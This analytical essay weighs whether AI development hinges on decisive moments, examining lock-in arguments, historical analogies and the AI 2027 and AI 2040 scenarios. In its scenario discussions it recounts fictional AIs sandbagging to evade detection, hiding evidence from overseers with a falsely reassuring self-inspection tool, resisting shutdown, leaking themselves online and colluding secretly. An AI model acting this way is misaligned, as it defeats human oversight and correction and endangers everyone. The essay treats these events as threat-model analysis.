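In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is developed, people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

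The first part of their argument is about memory. The authors of an old constitution can't explain how they would have applied it to a new case, but an AI system could store a detailed understanding of what its founders wanted. Copies would protect it from damage. If each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that a majority of three copies is wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent. But copying doesn't remove a mistake that all the copies share, so if the founders described their goals badly, the institution would preserve the bad description exactly.

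The second part is about motivation. Officials have their own ambitions, and their successors have different ones. An institution run by AI could have an untouched copy of the original system judge each hard case. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to a constitution that an AI system would interpret and enforce. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure of this part than of the first, because a system that keeps learning may slowly change its goals, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the intended goals.

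Finally, they review why states have fallen. Foreign armies ended some, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich". Others fell when rulers died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers joined a revolt. An institution that dominated the whole world and relied on machines would have no foreign enemies, mortal rulers or human soldiers. They also cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that removing one cause of collapse may achieve little while the others remain.

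Lasting a million years is also a demanding standard. An institution with a 1 per cent risk of ending each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. To have a better than even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million, and a single overlooked danger could easily be larger than that. But most people would call a decision decisive if its effects lasted a few centuries.

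*AGI and Lock-in* supports the idea that an institution could last for a very long time, but it gives little support to the rest of a decisive-moment plot. It examines what would be feasible, not what is likely. Its main case begins with a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up such an institution, rather than with a decision by a few people. It also describes rulers who at first seek only a few decades of stability and then gradually extend it, so lock-in may not happen at any single point.

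A reader of the Forethought post objected that anyone who fixes their goals forever will lose to competitors who can still change theirs. That has often happened to states and companies. The objection would be weaker if one institution already controlled so much that it had no competitors, so the argument for very long persistence depends on someone first gaining that much control.

### Is this the most influential time in history?

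Some philosophers have asked more generally whether the present is likely to be an unusually important time. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that people's new powers to transform the world and themselves made the next few centuries the most dangerous and decisive that humanity would face.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, questioned in a 2019 essay whether ours is the most influential century. He called a time influential if extra resources spent on direct action then would do more for the long-term future than the same resources spent at another time. If humanity lasts for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, MacAskill would give each century a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential before looking at any evidence. To raise that to 50%, we would need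 evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in another. He doubted that the arguments about AI or other dangers were that strong, and pointed out that people are prone to think their own time special.

His second argument was that knowledge grows. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have had little idea how. We know more, and our descendants will probably know even more, so it might be better to leave resources to them.

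The philosopher Toby Ord replied that an equal chance for every century is the wrong place to start. Some events, such as extinction or permanent lock-in, can happen only once and leave later people with less to decide. If each century has a chance h of settling the future for good, the chance that century number k does so is

h(1 − h)^(k − 1)

This is highest for the first century and falls after that. Nobody knows h, but a rule from the French mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate. If something hasn't happened in n periods, its chance of happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). Counting about 3,000 centuries since our species appeared gives a chance of 0.03 per cent for this century. Counting about 100 since farming began gives 1 per cent, and counting only two since the Industrial Revolution gives 25 per cent. The rule doesn't specify where to start counting, so much of the disagreement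 about AI comes from the choice of prior.

We also know that we are not a random sample of everyone who will ever live. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, stressed that if humanity has a long future, we are among its earliest members. MacAskill himself had noted that people still live on one planet and that growth is unusually fast. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the present rate can't be normal over the long run. These facts make the low starting figure much less of an obstacle to believing that our time is unusually influential, although a time can be unusual without being influential.

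MacAskill's argument is a good reason to ask for more evidence than a vivid scenario, but it isn't strong enough to justify dismissing specific evidence about AI. In the Forethought post, he gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years. In any case, Parfit was writing about centuries. This century could be the most influential of all because millions of people make important choices in it, without any one choice being decisive.

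### Slow diffusion through institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society, but over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of a method from the making of useful products, the first use of those products, and the slow changes in organisations and laws that let everyone benefit.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until about 1920. Owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

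If AI spreads like this, concentration is hard to sustain. Hospitals, courts, firms and regulators would make thousands of separate decisions about what to let AI systems do, and they could correct many of their mistakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that this would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves, because benefits and risks come from deployment. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who assume AGI will break down human institutions.

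*Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two pictures, identifies their main disagreement: in *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on repeated feedback from real use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI may well have gradual effects at first and still not remain like past technologies. This is a fair objection to the comparison with electricity, because electric motors did not help design better motors. A developer can also use its systems internally without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures, and Kastner's plot needs little more than that to begin.

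In November 2025, the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project lists among its posts. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how soon that could happen. On this account, the record of slow diffusion is good evidence about AI that still depends on people, but weaker evidence about AI that doesn't.

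### Losing control without a decisive moment

Even very powerful AI need not produce a decisive moment. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future without a coup, a plot by AI systems or a sudden leap in their abilities.

They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Companies that insist on human control lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies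 needs its citizens less, and those companies can spend their profits on changing the law.

Kastner's story depends on the same change, that those in power no longer need most people's work. One man exploits that change in his story, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could do harm without anyone exploiting it. Their account strengthens the case for persistence, because people who have lost their income and bargaining power would struggle to get them back. But it weighs against concentration, because in their account no single choice makes much difference when another firm or government would soon have made the same one.

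Oil states are a rough precedent, because governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. So governments can have reasons to answer to their people other than needing their labour, although Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

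A gradual process can also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That event would look like a turning point, but the long weakening before it would explain much more of the catastrophe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a future without such an event. According to The Washington Times (2025), he fears that people will come to rely on systems they can't understand, and that society could drift in a strange direction without anyone meaning harm.

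### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a Czech philosopher, thinks such accounts portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and hardly any that would hold the process back. People who lose their jobs or independence tend to organise, and others whose income depends on AI would organise to defend it. Countries would also develop differently, because their laws and welfare systems differ. He therefore expects the future to branch many times, and sometimes to reverse.

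He calls one possible break a *social singularity*, in which people expect superintelligence and this changes politics enough to redirect AI development before any such system exists. A forecast could then turn out wrong if enough people believe it and act to prevent what it predicts. Fisher and Severini had worried about the opposite effect, in which companies build superintelligence because they believe it is inevitable.

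Jedlička's precedents are mixed. When the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811–12, the British government sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of the early 1830s had more success. Hundreds were imprisoned or transported to Australia, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites, judged theirs the most effective of the machine-breaking movements because many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. These cases show that resistance can delay a technology, but they don't show that it usually changes the long-run result.

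He also cites the British Gauge Act of 1846, which ended the "gauge war" between railway companies, as a single decision that settled a technology's path. The act settled less than he suggests, because it required the narrower gauge on most new passenger lines but let the Great Western Railway keep its broad gauge in its own territory. Broad-gauge trains ran until 1892.

The critique achieves its main purpose of making a smooth slide into powerlessness less believable. It supports contingency more than a single decisive moment, because history branches through large movements that nobody controls, and Jedlička accepts that their timing is very hard to predict. He also grants that the gradual account could hold for years until a revolt breaks out. The revolt might then come too late, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the security forces. Strikes work only while employers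 need workers, so if both sides are right, people have the most power to change course early, when they have the least reason to revolt.

### What existing institutions do with a shock

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an article on the law and security site Lawfare, Nagar and Eaves (2026) treat AI as a shock that will magnify differences between countries. They draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Black Death as a critical juncture. They think AI could have an even stronger effect, because it affects many kinds of work at once, changes faster than the law, reaches countries very unequally, and looks completely different to different governments. The United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, while 2.2 billion people are still offline.

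Older rules can determine what happens when nobody has made a new one. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed faked images when they were reported for breaching copyright, but not when they were reported for breaching privacy. The platforms had a specific law to follow on copyright but none on privacy. China had passed rules against such fakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly.

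From this they draw the general rule that institutions will diverge more the faster AI improves and the fewer places have it. They cite an estimate from the research group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for the period since 2024, before a correction in March lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. Under the general rule, this faster doubling points to more divergence.

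The plague is weaker evidence than they allow. They write that western lords, unlike eastern ones, did not use their power to cap wages, but England passed laws to do exactly that, and the laws failed. The comparison better supports the view that conditions before a shock limit what any decision during it can achieve. If so, the choices that matter most for AI may be ones that governments made years earlier for other reasons, which counts against both concentration and foreseeability.

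Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, goes further and argues that societies have eventually absorbed every such shock, including printing, nuclear weapons and the exchange of crops and diseases after 1492. But while European states absorbed that exchange, many of the peoples of the Americas did not survive it. Makrehchi does allow that AI might bring extreme risks without precedent.

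Studies of recent crises also suggest that governments respond mostly with the institutions and powers they already have. Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, compares the financial crisis of 2007–08 with the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff, the powers and a shared understanding of how bank failures spread, and they acted within weeks. The Financial Stability Board, set up afterwards, grew out of a forum dating from 1999. The pandemic killed millions, but governments disagreed about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization couldn't make them cooperate. In 2025, its members adopted an agreement on pandemics that left important commitments non-binding.

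## How do AI 2027 and AI 2040 hold up against the historians' tests?

The American government in *AI 2027* also responds to a crisis with the means it already has when officials amend an existing contract to create the Oversight Committee. The decisive event in that scenario is the committee's vote, while in *AI 2040* it is a deal between the United States and China. Both plots depend on sensitivity, concentration, persistence and foreseeability, but to different degrees.

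### Changing two votes

The committee's vote fits the rule that an imagined change should be as small as possible. If one of the six members who want to keep using Agent-4 changes sides, the committee is tied at 5–5, and if two do, it votes 6–4 to slow down. Neither change requires a different president, different technology or a different China. The first consequences are also believable, because a committee that manages the company could restrict one system for a few weeks.

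But the slowdown ending needs much more than that. In it, the outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain's leaders accept the evidence. The heads of the next five American AI companies then let the President shut down their most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and they accept token payments and don't sue. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, researchers have built Safer-2, a system they can understand, with the goals they intended. If any of these steps fails, the vote may only postpone the disaster.

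DeepCent, the Chinese company, is the most obvious force that could bring events back to their old course. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead by slowing down. DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned, but Chinese leaders settle for a quick fix out of wishful thinking. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because it now has five times as much computing power. Without the other American companies' computers, the vote might only have changed which misaligned system took over.

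In the race ending of AI 2027, the President could still have undone much of the harm by accepting China's offer of a pause, and most Americans favour talks. AI 2027 does explain why people fail to correct their mistake. Agent-5 keeps alarming evidence from the committee, and it builds a tool for inspecting its own thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless. Governments have often had dishonest advisers, but seldom one that produced nearly all their evidence. If AI systems could do this, the forces that usually return history to its course would be weaker.

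The vote also depends on an earlier accident. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that Agent-4 had expected something like the noise experiment that gave it away. It deliberately did badly on some unrelated tasks that it thought the researchers would use for comparison, but it guessed the wrong ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught such a system. If Agent-4 had guessed correctly, there might have been no memo, leak or committee. A historian in the scenario could make as good a case for the guess as the turning point as for the vote, much as historians of 1914 can choose between a driver's wrong turn and the decisions in Vienna.

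The vote therefore passes the test for its effects over the next few months. The larger claim, that two votes decide whether humanity survives, depends on a long series of later choices that could have gone either way.

### Two rivals one month behind

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors are several months behind it, so only China limits its choices. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. The author, who wrote it on a research training programme with help from Kokotajlo's team, thought this was closer to the real industry at the start of 2026. The other main change from AI 2027 is that Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down.

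A whistleblower leaks the memo in October, as before, but no committee votes on it. The President has Agent-4 and Elaris's system test each other, receives an ambiguous report, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. This order is more cautious than either vote in AI 2027, but it comes too late because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy. In November Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet, and more than a dozen governments begin to use it. The crisis ends with a public treaty and a secret bargain among the AI systems that gives the two misaligned ones three quarters of the universe beyond Earth.

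Kokotajlo admits in his comments that the slowdown ending of AI 2027 is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. The flaw is serious because a decision to shut a system down can settle the future only if people still control the system when they decide.

A toy calculation shows how rivals reduce the importance of one company's decision. Suppose that any company that races brings disaster, and that each of the other companies races with probability one half, independently of the rest. If a company with n rivals holds back, the chance of safety is

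(1/2)ⁿ

If a company has no rivals, holding back guarantees safety, but if it has two, holding back gives only a one in four chance of safety because both rivals must hold back too. Racing leads to disaster in either case, so the company's decision changes the chance of safety by 100 percentage points with no rivals and by 25 with two.

Companies also watch one another, so restraint may spread. If one company's restraint raises each rival's chance of holding back to 80 per cent, the chance of safety rises to 64 per cent. That company's decision would then matter a good deal, mainly through its influence on rivals.

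The January scenario is more hopeful about competition. It argues that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment, and that its system might protect people from the others. If one such success is enough and each company has an independent 30 per cent chance of achieving it, one company gives people a 30 per cent chance of safety and three give them about 66 per cent. But each company then matters less, because the other two already provide a 51 per cent chance between them, and even certain success at the third would add only 49 points. Under both assumptions, rivals make a single company's choice less decisive, whether they make the future safer or more dangerous.

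The author was surprised that the ending came out so much like AI 2027's slowdown ending after such a different middle. Two other endings had run into problems. This might suggest that events tend towards that kind of settlement whatever happens in October. But the author had borrowed the idea of a treaty-enforcing AI from AI 2027, and admits that the resemblance may show a lack of imagination. Because the same person wrote both endings, their resemblance is weaker evidence than a resemblance between two real revolutions would be. The author also found it hard to say whether the treaty would hold or collapse into world war, and chose the branch where it holds largely because it was easier to model.

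### Who decides, and for how long?

Ten people vote in AI 2027, but others determine what they can choose. The safety researchers find the evidence, the whistleblower makes it public, and OpenBrain's employees stop the White House from replacing their chief executive. After the vote, the outcome depends on two presidents' governments, the heads of several companies, and hundreds of researchers. Control over the result is therefore less concentrated than control over the vote.

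Even so, the group is small by historical standards. Kokotajlo and Lifland count, in their footnotes, about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials in the company's secret project. Congress and the courts know too little about the project, and are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President to step in. The studies of kings and autocrats found that individuals matter most under these conditions. The claim that power is concentrated, in this weaker form, is the most believable of the four in AI 2027. It depends more on secrecy than on a close vote, and a government could reduce that secrecy years earlier.

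The two endings of AI 2027 differ in how well their outcomes persist. The race ending is permanent because nobody can reverse extinction, although the vote that leads to it stands only because nobody reverses it while they still can. One good decision isn't enough to secure the slowdown ending, which needs people to go on making good decisions. In February 2028, the President chooses to try to defeat China rather than make a deal with it, and the risk of war rises. AI 2027 also doesn't present the prosperous world at the end as settled, and predicts that it will have changed much more dramatically by 2035 or so.

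AI 2027 forecasts a type of situation, in which researchers have worrying but inconclusive evidence about a powerful system and a rival is close behind. It doesn't claim to predict that a committee will vote in a particular month, which nobody in 2025 could have known. This is useful foresight, similar to knowing that a sickly king's death will cause trouble. People in the story also recognise the danger before the vote, because the safety team explains it to them.

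The January scenario is less encouraging about foresight. Washington concentrates on the leaked memo and the tests, but the most important event is a theft that has already happened without OpenBrain knowing. The presidential election of November 2028 is the one political event whose date any reader could look up. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, however, all the candidates promise much the same mixture of beating China and staying safe, so the election is a doubtful turning point.

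### Critics who deny the fork

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and prominent critic of predictions about AI, objected that AI 2027 gets much of its force from vivid detail and doesn't give probabilities for its steps. The psychological experiments support his first point, since people who imagine an event in detail tend to expect it more. On his second point, the authors did publish separate forecasts of when AI systems would reach certain abilities, but the story doesn't give the chance of disaster after each result of the vote, which a reader needs to judge whether the vote is decisive.

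In their defence, the authors had already warned readers about their growing uncertainty. They also say in a footnote that they are emphatically not trying to make their prediction come true, because they hope it doesn't. These warnings answer the charge of overconfidence fairly well, but they don't supply the missing probabilities.

Some evidence supports their other defence, that people can correct a story when it is concrete. AI 2027 describes exactly how people shut Agent-4 down, so another writer could ask why Agent-4 doesn't resist, and Kokotajlo accepted the criticism. A vague warning about misaligned AI would have hidden the problem. But the correction came only from another story, and the corrected version could be just as wrong.

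Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, finds only the race ending realistic. If he is right, the committee's vote hardly matters, because it would only make people die a little sooner or a little later. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the committee would face this choice at all, because they don't expect a company to develop superintelligence in near isolation.

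The vote matters only if alignment is hard enough that OpenBrain's quick fixes fail, but easy enough that researchers can solve it in a few months with better methods and more people. Suppose the chance that quick fixes would work is 30 per cent, that only the slower approach would work is 20 per cent, and that neither would work is 50 per cent. The vote would then decide the outcome in one case out of five. These figures are invented, but the authors give reason to think that the range of difficulty in which the vote matters could be narrow. They call alignment a young science, in which people can find an expert to declare almost any plan safe, yet their slowdown ending goes from the vote to an aligned system in about three months.

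Harms may be too confident about what a few extra months could achieve, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. But his objection shows that the committee's importance depends on a technical fact that its members can't decide by voting. What companies would choose also matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that most people they have talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to need to slow down at all. If so, a real vote would probably be less close than 6–4.

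### The deal in AI 2040

The same team wrote *AI 2040* partly to test its own advice. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the test as trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. It argues that many proposals fail this test, and that the difficulties show how to improve them.

Writing a story in which a policy works is a sensible way to find gaps in the policy, because the writer has to decide who acts first and how a rival would respond. Failure is more informative than success, though. If nobody can write a believable story, governments have a reason to look for another policy. A believable story shows only that the policy might work in circumstances the writer chose.

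According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the American and Chinese governments in AI 2040 take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous buildings that use as much electricity as a power station produces. The inspection technology would take another year or two to develop. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them to work on alignment before allowing superintelligence in 2040.

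This starting point fails the rule of the smallest change. Alexander explains that the writers had the United States make only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. An America that chooses wisely for more than ten years would differ from the real one in far more than one decision. A recommendation doesn't have to meet the same standard as a historical counterfactual, because it is meant to change what the government does. But a scenario that assumes so many good choices can't show that one presidential proposal would be enough.

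AI 2027, in which the team tried to predict what governments would do, is awkward evidence against the first step. In its race ending, an American president refuses a treaty. In its slowdown ending, diplomats discuss an agreement in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither country wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the other's inspections. AI 2040 answers the problem of inspections in detail, but it deals with the problem of political will mostly by assuming a better government.

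The writer Dave Friedman objects that the bargaining interests of the United States and China would defeat the plan. Alexander reports that the team expects China to accept partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States would have to give up its lead.

A simple inequality, which comes from neither of them, shows what the American president would have to believe. Let w be the leading country's chance of winning a race, and d the chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone. Suppose that a deal gives each side half the benefits but still carries a chance c of disaster. The leader should then prefer the deal if

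(1 − c)/2 > (1 − d)w

If c is 5 per cent and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the leader should prefer the deal only if it thinks the risk of disaster from racing is above about 41 per cent. If its chance of winning is 60 per cent, the threshold falls to about 21 per cent. The weaker country, with a 20 or 40 per cent chance of winning, should prefer the deal even if racing carries no risk of disaster.

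Friedman's objection is therefore strong if the president thinks America is well ahead and the danger is small. It is much weaker if several alarming events have changed the president's mind about the danger, as happens at the start of AI 2040. A deal could also give the leading country more than half. The main question is whether political leaders would fear the race enough, and soon enough, to give up an advantage. The history of arms control gives some reason for hope, but governments have usually kept the weapons they considered essential.

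The team itself doubts that a deal would last. Alexander cites as precedents the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A deal on AI with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be 35 per cent.

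In AI 2040, the deal only has to last until people solve alignment. Axios reports the researchers' view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. This claim is more modest than the one in AI 2027, and it fits the history of technology better, because governments have delayed inventions more often than they have prevented them.

The team also calculated that if China secretly kept the other 1.5 per cent of chips, it would need more than ten years to build a dangerously superior system with them. But as chips and methods improve, far fewer computers might eventually be enough. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers could publish such an efficient method at any time. The team replied that its plan already includes significant attempts to slow progress in methods, and that tighter restrictions on what researchers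 may say to one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. One member conceded that Plan S, an alternative that aims for a much longer delay, might be better than Plan A.

The deal begins with two leaders, but its success depends on inspectors, chipmakers, engineers and later governments. It is feasible only because so few companies can design or make advanced chips, a structural condition that may not last. A president who wants such a deal needs to act while the chips are still easy to count, but doesn't need to foresee a particular date. Alexander recommends having a plan ready for whenever a crisis comes, which requires less foresight than predicting the decisive month.

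### Other places to put the forks

A writer can also describe several futures without making the outcome depend on one decision. *The future of AI*, by the European research organisation Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The centre chose them for their variety as well as their plausibility, so that governments could test a policy against all five. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the UK Government Office for Science took a similar approach, with five scenarios for 2030 that range from slower-than-expected progress to a rapid take-off.

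This design avoids the claim that everything depends on one moment. A ministry can ask whether a plan for unemployment would still be useful if progress stalled. But a plan that works in four scenarios out of five doesn't have an 80 per cent chance of success, because nobody chose the scenarios at random or to be equally likely. The sets are not wholly independent of AI 2027 either, since the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including that one. Five separate stories are also less useful than one branching story for showing which decisions would lead from one future to another.

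Kouichi Takahashi, a Japanese researcher, chose different branch points in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). He described four outcomes. A single superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, or politics and competition might prevent any one system from doing so. Many AI systems might depend on one another and become practically impossible to stop. Or AI might remain below the human level. The outcome depends on physical and economic constraints, such as how efficiently a machine can use energy, how quickly it can replace its own hardware, and how large an advantage it can gain over its rivals.

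No committee chooses most of these constraints, so Takahashi's forks are closer to Braudel's slow conditions than to a vote. A vote like the one in AI 2027 might still matter enormously if computing needs little energy and a small lead grows quickly. It might matter very little if new hardware takes years to build, because rivals and regulators would have time to respond. Researchers can study some of these constraints now, for example by measuring how much AI progress slows when a laboratory has fewer chips.
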